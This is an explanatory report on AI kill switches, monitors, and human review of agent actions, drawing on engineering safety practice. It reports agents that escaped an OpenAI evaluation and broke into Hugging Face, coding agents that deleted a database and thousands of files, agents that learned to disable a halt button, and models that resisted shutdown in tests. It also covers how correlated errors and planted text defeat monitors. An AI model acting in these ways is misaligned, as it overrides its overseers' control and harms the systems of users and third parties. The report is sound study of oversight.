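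In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall describes a proposal by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, for chips that would stop unless they received a signal every minute, much like a streetcar with a dead man's switch. The design would not rely on a stop command, which the system might block, but a fault in the signal could also stop chips when nothing else was wrong.

For a single site, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND tells Hall that a cut-off is probably trivial and amounts to unplugging a cable. Outsiders would find it harder. Colgan and colleagues place disconnection from the electricity grid at the end of a six-step ladder of responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly. The earlier steps are:

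1. detecting the problem;
2. cutting network access or revoking credentials voluntarily;
3. shutting down the model;
4. having the data-centre operator shut down the site;
5. forcing network companies to disconnect it.

Even cutting a data centre off from the grid might not stop it quickly. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also need to find the right building and have the legal authority to act. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so officials would have many more places to search, and these are smaller and less visible.

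### When one switch is not enough

Each of these stops acts in one place, but an agent's activity can continue in others. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares four kinds of system. An escalator stops with one button. A process plant has to shut down in sequence, and a stop in one place on a railway affects trains elsewhere. Control of AI agents is divided among several parties, activity can continue after one of them acts, and the agent may work around the stop.

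The Hugging Face break-in shows how these difficulties combine. On 27 June 2026 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI might have been able to end the activity then by halting its own test. The agents later got into Hugging Face, as well as an environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

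Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems without knowing whose agents they were. It closed the routes the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the compromised credentials, as eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. OpenAI could switch the agents off but had no control over the credentials at Hugging Face, which could only shut the agents out of its own systems.

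Feldgoise and colleagues therefore recommend examining the incident before choosing a switch. Responders need to find out where the activity comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that the stop worked. For a person misusing a commercial model, blocking an address or closing an account may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops, which their owners would have to coordinate.

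Such stops have often been missing. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where someone could have intervened but nobody did, the missing means were mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms.

Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. If detection takes one hour, the decision two and the disconnection one, the response takes four hours in total, and an agent that can copy itself elsewhere in three will already be running there when the power is cut. Vermeer thinks local cut-offs could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but calls stopping an AI on a global scale "almost impossible".

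## What automatic stops cost and how they can go wrong

A stop prevents harm only if it arrives before the harm does. If t_harm is the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and irreversible damage, the operator needs

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_harm

A person may have only seconds to stop a coding agent. The coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Another agent, running on Claude Code, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'I broke something'*. At a steady pace, that is nearly 500 files a second, so a person who stopped the agent after 30 seconds would have lost about 14,000. An inline monitor can score a command within milliseconds and hold it before it deletes any files.

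People can be slow to act even when danger is obvious. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. A sensor that cut the power would not have needed a bystander to act.

### The harm a stop can do

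Anyone can also press the same button without cause, Perez points out, and the sudden halt may injure people on the escalator. Engineers call a shutdown when nothing is wrong a *spurious trip*. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list its effects on a plant: lost production, strain on the equipment, staff who lose confidence in the alarm, and extra danger during the restart. Sometimes a needless activation itself causes an accident, as when an airbag inflates in a car that is driving normally.

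The harm from halting software depends largely on when the halt comes. Suppose the coding agent is moving customers' orders to a new table and has deleted the old rows but not yet written the new ones. A halt at that moment loses the orders it was meant to protect. Databases can group changes into a transaction and undo them all if the job doesn't finish. But a transaction can't undo a sent email or a card payment, and Khan showed that some agent software may repeat a payment when the job resumes.

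Other people may also depend on the agent. If it restarts failed servers overnight, stopping it because of a suspicious database command could leave them down until morning. The withdrawal of Fable 5 similarly disrupted people who relied on it, on a much larger scale.

Outsiders could also trigger automatic stops on purpose. A rival could plant alarming text in a web page or file that the agent will read, and the text would only have to raise the probe's score. The high-stakes probe reacted to the single word "emergency", which suggests that this might not be difficult. If a person has to clear every halt, a stream of false alarms could keep the agent halted and distract staff from real ones. Narrow stops limit the damage because they let an attacker block only one command rather than shut down the whole service.

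### Failure on demand and spurious trips

Industrial engineers measure a safety system's two kinds of error separately. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the safety system does nothing when a real danger arises. The *spurious trip rate* is how often it shuts the plant down when there is no danger. For a monitor that stops an AI agent on every alert, the probability of failure on demand corresponds to the false negative rate. The spurious trip rate depends on both the false positive rate and how many harmless actions the agent takes. If the false positive rate is 1%, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day will be stopped unnecessarily about ten times a day.

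IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate, which is how often the system shuts down when nothing is wrong. According to *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020), safety engineers often concentrate on failure on demand, where the system doesn't act when it is needed, and are unfamiliar with the spurious trip rate.

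Installing several sensors and having them vote can reduce both errors. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) gives an example in which a single sensor fails to trip the system 3.3% of the times it is needed. If either of two sensors can trip the system, the failure rate drops to 0.14%, but spurious trips double. If both sensors must agree, spurious trips become about 1,500 times rarer than with one sensor, but the failure rate rises to 6.6%. With three sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, the failure rate is 0.43% and spurious trips are about 500 times rarer than with one sensor. Plants often choose this arrangement when they need high safety but can't tolerate frequent false shutdowns.

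The same arithmetic applies to AI monitors. Suppose three monitors each miss a share m of attacks and falsely trip on a share f of harmless actions, and that their errors are independent. A two-out-of-three vote misses an attack if at least two monitors miss it, and trips falsely if at least two raise a false alarm:

missed attacks = 3m²(1 − m) + m³

false trips = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

If each of three monitors independently misses 10% of attacks and trips on 1% of harmless actions, a two-of-three vote misses 2.8% of attacks and trips on 0.03% of harmless actions, so it beats a single monitor on both measures. Letting any one of the three trip the system reduces misses to 0.1% but raises false trips to 3%.

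### When the monitors share a weakness

These figures are too optimistic if a single cause can make all three monitors fail at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors connected to the process through the same small pipe. If solids plug the pipe, neither sensor can measure the process pressure, however reliable each one is. Three probes that read the same activations have a similar weakness, and three monitors trained on the same examples may all miss the same kind of attack.

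Engineers often describe this with a *beta factor*, β, the share of one sensor's failures that come from a cause affecting every sensor. If each monitor misses a share m of attacks, a share βm gets past all of them for this reason, and no voting rule can catch those attacks. For both misses and false trips, the table compares fully independent errors with the case where β = 30% and the remaining errors are independent.

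| Rule for stopping | Misses, independent errors | False trips, independent errors | Misses, 30% shared | False trips, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| All three | 27% | 0.0001% | 23% | 0.3% |

Two-out-of-three voting still performs better than one monitor, but it produces ten times as many false trips as we would expect if the monitors' errors were independent. For the any-one rule, the largest increase is in missed attacks, which are thirty times as common as we would expect under the same assumption.

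A standard checklist gives a β of 1% to 10% for industrial sensors, but 30% may be realistic for AI monitors. With the miss rates in the table, a β of 30% implies a correlation of 0.28 between two monitors' misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found the same figure. It used linear probes on pairs of open-weight models to judge whether claims were true, and measured how often both probes accepted the same false claim. The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated. Accepting a false claim is a different mistake from missing an attack, so the match is only suggestive.

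Pairing models from different developers helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Adding monitors doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. With k judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

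k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges' votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. Developers can't count on better models to fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

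Programs written separately can fail on the same inputs because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, a difficulty that predates language models. In the 1980s, for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without discussing it with each other. They ran each version on a million test cases. Most of the programs were correct more than 99.9% of the time, but their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed together.

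Monitors that use different information, such as the probe and text classifier that Cunningham and colleagues combined, are less likely to fail together, although Karne's tests show that they can still miss the same attacks. For the coding agent, a program that checks whether a command would remove live orders might add a useful third vote. The program wouldn't be trained, so it would share no training data with the probe, but it could still fail if someone had mislabelled the tables.

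### Systems that cannot simply stop

Voting reduces the number of wrongful stops, but whether a stop is safe depends on the system. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that each ran two separately written programs and compared their results. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red, and a train can usually wait safely at a red signal. An aircraft has to keep flying. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the programs controlling the slats and flaps on the wings disconnected that system after a short delay, and backup procedures let the crew continue and land.

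For machines that must keep working, engineers often add a *fallback controller*. A complex controller does the job in normal conditions, and a much simpler one, which engineers can test thoroughly, stands ready beside it. A monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's next action would produce:

- if the fallback could still bring the machine to safety from that state, the monitor allows the action;
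- if it could not, the fallback takes over now.

If a learned planner is flying a drone towards a wall, the monitor has to switch to a fallback controller while there is still room to brake. The fallback then slows the drone and makes it hover or land. Cutting the motors would also end the planner's control, but the drone would fall. Some fighter aircraft have a similar system that rolls the wings level and pulls up when a crash into the ground is imminent.

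The chat service that passes a blocked request to a weaker model uses a mild version of this idea. For the coding agent, a fallback could be a short script that undoes unfinished database changes and leaves the database running for customers, though it would not finish the engineer's job. Nobody has a simple, well-tested program that can take over a whole open-ended task, so for such work a fallback can usually only leave things in order. A fallback must also not depend on whatever has failed, so a second language model with the same blind spots and credentials would make a poor backup. The choice between fail-open and fail-closed settings also depends on whether the service can stop safely, because failing closed is unsafe if it can't.

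### What happened when stock markets halted

Stock exchanges have long used automatic stops. A market-wide *circuit breaker* suspends trading when prices move too far in a day, to give investors time to think. China introduced one at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The rule closed the market on 4 and 7 January, and regulators then suspended it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market, made it take longer to settle on a new price, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

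One suspected reason is the *magnet effect*. An investor who expects a halt may sell early to avoid being trapped, and that sale pushes the price closer to the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled a market with and without a breaker. With the breaker, volatility rose sharply as prices approached the threshold, which made a halt more likely. They also found support for the model's predictions in market data. In an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), they write that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of the trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

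The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe the same sell-off with and without a halt. Selling that speeds up near the threshold may be a response to the threshold or to the news that was already driving prices down. A model can separate these two causes, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) offers more direct but narrower evidence. Individual stocks can have daily price ceilings, and by one measure the pull towards these ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt. The study covered a small group of stocks that reached their ceilings during the collapse, so it is better evidence about rushed buying than about rushed selling.

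The design of the trigger may also matter. In the theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker when volatility triggers the halt than when a set price level does.

The comparison with AI depends on who can see the stop coming. Investors can watch the index approach a published threshold, but a model normally has no access to its probe's score, so an agent would not know to rush before a stop. The people using it might anticipate one. Customers who expected a widely used model to be withdrawn could rush their remaining jobs through it, and an attacker who knew that the provider closes accounts after one warning would have a reason to send the most damaging request first. China's halts also stopped everyone at once, so they are a better guide to withdrawing a model than to holding a single command.

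### Learning to avoid the off switch

During training, an AI system could also learn to anticipate stops. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a system to collect more reward, and *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a run cut short usually earns less. Training can then reward anything that keeps the run going, including disabling the off switch.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a small test in which an agent, on its way to a goal, must cross a tile where it has a 50% chance of being halted. The agent can first step on a button that disables the halt. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points and the detour to the button loses 2. Going straight to the goal then earns 5 points on average, while disabling the halt earns 8. An agent that learns only from reward will learn to press the button, even if nothing in its design concerns survival.

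Orseau and Armstrong proposed a remedy in 2016 called *safe interruptibility*, which means that the agent neither seeks nor avoids interruption. In their set-up, an operator's button replaces the agent's choice of action:

- with probability I × θ_t, the agent follows the interruption policy, such as "stand still";
- otherwise, it follows its own policy.

The variable I is 1 when the button is pressed and 0 otherwise. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that θ_t, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, stays below 1 early on so that the agent gets enough uninterrupted experience to learn the task. It then rises towards 1 so that the agent eventually obeys every interruption. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

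Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Many methods learn a value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Two common methods update it towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, even if the operator forced the agent to stand still, so a halt does not lower the estimated value of the earlier step. Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent took, including a forced one, so it learns to avoid places where halts are common.

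*AI Safety Gridworlds* also lists policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, as not safely interruptible without changes. Developers could leave interrupted runs out of the reward calculation instead of counting them as failures. But the model would then learn nothing from the halt about the behaviour that caused it, so developers would need a separate training signal to correct that behaviour. *Enter the Matrix* proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it continues to collect reward, so that a halt does not reduce its reward.

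### Reasons to accept a stop

Instead of making an agent indifferent to a stop, one could give it a reason to accept one. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, shows how. An agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person who may switch it off. The action is worth u to the person, but the agent doesn't know u. If the person always judges correctly, the three choices are worth

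- acting at once: E[u];
- switching off: 0;
- waiting: E[max(u, 0)].

Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for a person to review the action is worth 8 if the person never makes mistakes, because they block the harmful case. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so acting at once is better when e is above one third. An agent that is already certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting.

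*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) uses the same reasoning against the view that capable agents will naturally resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing will try to keep anyone from pressing its off switch. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. Once a person asks, the agent has new evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also value respecting the request in itself. The disagreement therefore depends on how much weight trained systems give to human preferences, which neither argument can establish.

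Tests of whether real models resist shutdown have had mixed results. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad discusses, three of thirteen models usually carried on with a task after learning that they were about to be shut down. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of them, but not in the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated it in the three leading models they tested. This suggests that much of the apparent resistance came from conflicting instructions, since the models had also been told to finish the task. Thorstad adds that Schlatter's study covered a single task in which no serious harm was at stake. The models are also older than those now in use, so the results don't show whether current models would resist a stop in a real emergency.

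Some researchers would rather train the tendency out in advance. Cullen and colleagues reward agents for having no preference between short and long runs, so that they have nothing to gain by postponing a shutdown. In simple grid games, their agents learned to choose each possible length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that agents trained this way get less useful work done. If a short run yields one coin and a longer one yields ten, a fully neutral agent picks the short run half the time and averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect ten. The loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness omits this loss, because it compares runs only with others of the same length.

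## Sending high-stakes decisions to human reviewers

In the off-switch game, waiting for a person's decision is worthwhile only if that person usually judges correctly. The same is true of a monitor that holds a command until a person approves or rejects it. An operator has to decide which cases justify the interruption and know how often the reviewer will get them right.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

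The simplest way to identify high-stakes requests is by subject. McKenzie and colleagues give investment and medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot as examples of high-stakes use. Subject labels are easy to apply but crude, since a question about the dose of a child's medicine and one about how to spell the medicine's name are both medical.

For agents, the kind of action is often more informative. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, sorts the actions of everyday assistants into four categories that people without technical training can recognise: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Yan also had a language model label software tools by what they can do, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of rules that blocked one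 type of action, relying on these labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and stopped 4% of the rest. Each label covers a whole tool rather than a single command, so a database tool would get the same label whether the coding agent was deleting a test table or the live orders.

Another test is whether anyone can undo the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that only read files skip the classifier. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can reverse them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the command. For example, a deleted database table can be restored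 with little loss only if there is a recent, working backup.

Operators can also rate how severe an action's possible harm is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A separate scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action, because the same deletion can be accidental in one session and requested in another.

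Finally, an operator can send doubtful cases to a person, much as a cascade passes them to a larger model. The decision to interrupt a reviewer should depend on the probability of harm and how serious each possible mistake would be, not on uncertainty alone. A monitor may be unsure whether a joke is rude, for example, but a mistake there would do too little harm to justify a review.

### When to continue, halt or ask

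Let p be the probability that an action is harmful. Let H be the cost of the harm, W the cost of halting a harmless action, and c the cost of a review. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, the expected costs are

- continue: pH
- halt: (1 − p)W
- ask: c

If p is the probability of harm, H is the loss from that harm, W is the loss from a wrongful halt and c is the loss from a review, then continuing has a lower expected loss than asking a person when pH < c, or p < c/H. Halting has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − p)W < c, or p > 1 − c/W. For example, if H is 1,000,000, W is 1,000 and c is 50, the system should continue when p is below 0.00005, halt when p is above 0.95, and ask a person in between.

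Without a reviewer, the system would have to choose between continuing and halting, which have equal expected losses at p = W/(H + W), or about 0.001. A review is most useful at that point, where it reduces the expected loss by about 950.

The rule requires the probability that an action is harmful. A probe's raw score is a poor estimate of this, but an operator can estimate it from the base rate and the monitor's error rates. For the company whose agents take 100,000 actions a month, a flagged action has about an 8% chance of being harmful, so the system should send it to a reviewer. But ten of the 98,911 actions that the monitor passes are also harmful, a probability of about 0.01%, which is twice the lower threshold. The rule would therefore send every action to a reviewer. Reviewing the unflagged actions would cost about 4.9 million and prevent 10 million in harm, but only if reviewers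 made no mistakes and had unlimited time, which is not true at any company.

### Reviewers who make mistakes and queues that fill up

Suppose the reviewer approves a share m of harmful actions and refuses a share r of harmless ones. Asking now costs

c + pmH + (1 − p)rW

and the two thresholds become

continue below (c + rW) / ((1 − m)H + rW)

halt above ((1 − r)W − c) / ((1 − r)W + mH)

In the table, the costs stay the same and only the reviewer changes. The last row is close to what Anthropic measured among users of a coding agent, in an experiment described below.

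| Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Continue below | Halt above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.011% | 0.9% |
| 86% | 3% | 0.06% | 0.11% |

A fairly good reviewer, who misses one harmful action in ten, lowers the upper threshold from 95% to 0.9%, because a missed harm costs a thousand times as much as a wrongful halt. At the 8% probability of a typical alert, asking this reviewer would cost about 8,400 on average, mostly from harms the reviewer lets through, while halting would cost about 900. The alert should therefore stop the action automatically, and someone can then investigate without time pressure whether to lift the stop. With the worst reviewer in the table, asking helps in almost no range of probabilities.

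Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour. If ten cases an hour arrive at random, the simplest standard model of a queue gives an average wait of 25 minutes. At 11.5 cases an hour the wait is nearly two hours, and at 12 or more the queue grows without limit. An operator who hires just enough reviewers for the average load will therefore have long delays.

Delay adds to the cost of a review because the held work isn't getting done. If waiting raises that cost from 50 to 500, the system should send even a perfect reviewer only cases where the probability of harm is between 0.05% and 50%. The system also needs a rule for cases that nobody reviews in time. With these costs, it should halt if the probability is above 0.1% and otherwise continue. If it instead approved every request after a timeout, attackers could get a harmful command through by first filling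 the queue with harmless alerts.

### One monitor with two thresholds

An operator can set one threshold for automatic action and a lower one for calling a person. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Automata from Agent Traces*, with a monitor that reads an agent's actions instead of its activations. They reduced each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching, editing and submitting, and mapped which activities tend to follow which. The monitor follows a new run on this map as it proceeds and measures how much the agent is looping. It predicts whether the agent will fail at its task, not whether it will do harm.

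Cho and colleagues tested the monitor on SWE-agent, a system that tries to fix software bugs. At the highest threshold, every alert was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3% of the failing runs. They suggest this setting for automatic intervention, such as resetting the agent, where false alarms are disruptive. At the lowest threshold they list, the monitor caught 85.2% of failures and 86.4% of its alerts were correct. They consider this setting suitable for alerting a person. It also gave earlier warning, on average 39% of the way through a run instead of 59% at the highest threshold.

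However, 84.3% of all the runs failed, so an operator who raised an alert on every run would have been right almost as often as the lower threshold, at 86.4%. These figures imply that the lower threshold also flagged about 72% of the runs that succeeded. The strict threshold raised about 38 alerts in 400 test runs, all of them correct. If 38 runs were picked at random, they would all be failures less than once in 600 tries. Even so, 38 correct alerts are consistent with up to 8% of the strict threshold's alerts being false in the long run. Using the two thresholds for different purposes is sensible, but if failures were as rare as serious harm usually is, the lower threshold would send the reviewer mostly false alarms.

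### How often people simply approve

Coding agents provide the largest body of data on human approval because they ask for it so often. Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests according to Anthropic's first description of auto mode, and 97% according to the later one. Most of these requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than single commands. Many users now skip reviewing commands entirely, and in Anthropic's figures for mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

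To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

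Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers had less to lose than real engineers because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so having both check every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if they review more carefully than the testers did.

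People who review carefully in one part of their job may not do so in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger is evidently not enough to make people review carefully. The developers reported their own behavior, and Wu and colleagues did not intend the sample to be representative.

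Counting approvals may also be the wrong way to measure how closely experienced users supervise an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions in which experienced users both auto-approved actions and interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks odd. This can work when a task goes wrong slowly, but it would not have saved the database that an agent deleted in nine seconds.

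Yan tested people outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The participants used one of three systems:

| Who decides | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
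| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions. In the group with rules, participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came back to them for approval. Perhaps they assumed that anything their own rules had not blocked was probably acceptable. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison was not fully randomized. Participants felt about equally in control under all three systems, so an operator can't judge the quality of review by asking the reviewers.

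Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. The tasks differed in many ways, but part of the reason is probably that the testers rarely saw anything they needed to block. They met one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, whereas more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were unrequested. A real reviewer's work is usually closer to the testers'.

### Automation bias

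*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people who work with a machine's advice may follow advice that is wrong, or overlook a problem because the machine did not point it out. A reviewer of agent actions may also defer to either of two conflicting sources, the agent, whose request implies that the command is reasonable, or the monitor, whose alert implies that it is not.

The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the researchers invented the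 suggestions, the results don't measure how often a real system gives bad advice.

Language models have the same effect on doctors trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their average includes the three cases with correct advice, so the difference was probably larger on the three with errors. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM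 Clinician.

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, with people rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the United States Military Academy with the general public. 9.0% of one group and 3.9% of the other followed incorrect AI advice, and both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. For a reviewer, that would mean needless refusals, which are less harmful than missed harm in the example above but still do serious damage if there are many.

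The setting probably explains much of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while several of the nine relied on paid online participants with no stake in the answer and little knowledge of the subject. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a familiar task, but the physicians' trial and the mammogram study show that expertise does not always prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

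### Alarm fatigue

Staff in intensive care units work with monitors that sound alarms all day. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, many of them silent on-screen messages, and 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false, slightly less than the share of false alerts about the company's agents.

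Even correct alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. An operator who counts only false positives will therefore underestimate the burden on reviewers. For example, an alert that a coding agent is about to delete data may be accurate but still waste the engineer's time if the data are test tables the engineer wanted removed.

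*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses respond by ignoring alarms or switching them off. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that none of the staff on duty remembered hearing. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found that nurses' fatigue scores averaged 27.6 where less than 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 where more than 70% needed none. A survey like this can't show which causes which, but the pattern agrees with the fall from 17% to 5% over a long session in Anthropic's study.

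### Officials who oversee algorithms

Governments often respond to concerns about an algorithm by requiring a person to make the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies and found little evidence to support them. Some of the policies only restrict decisions made without any human involvement, so an official who approves everything still complies. Others require the official to have discretion, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. The European Union has since written human oversight into Article 14 of its AI Act.

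Green argues that officials do badly both when they accept an algorithm's output and when they override it. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were correct. American judges regularly override risk-assessment software, but often to detain people it recommended releasing. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

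His second objection is that oversight makes flawed systems look safe. Agencies can adopt an unreliable algorithm because a person will check it, and then blame that person when it fails. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm in writing and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption.

Most of this evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will return to court, which nobody can check at the time. Reviewers of AI agents should be able to do better, because an engineer can check whether a table holds live orders. Green also cites a more encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. But his main demand applies equally to AI monitoring, so a company that counts human review as a safeguard should have measured how often its reviewers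 catch problems.

### Which remedies work

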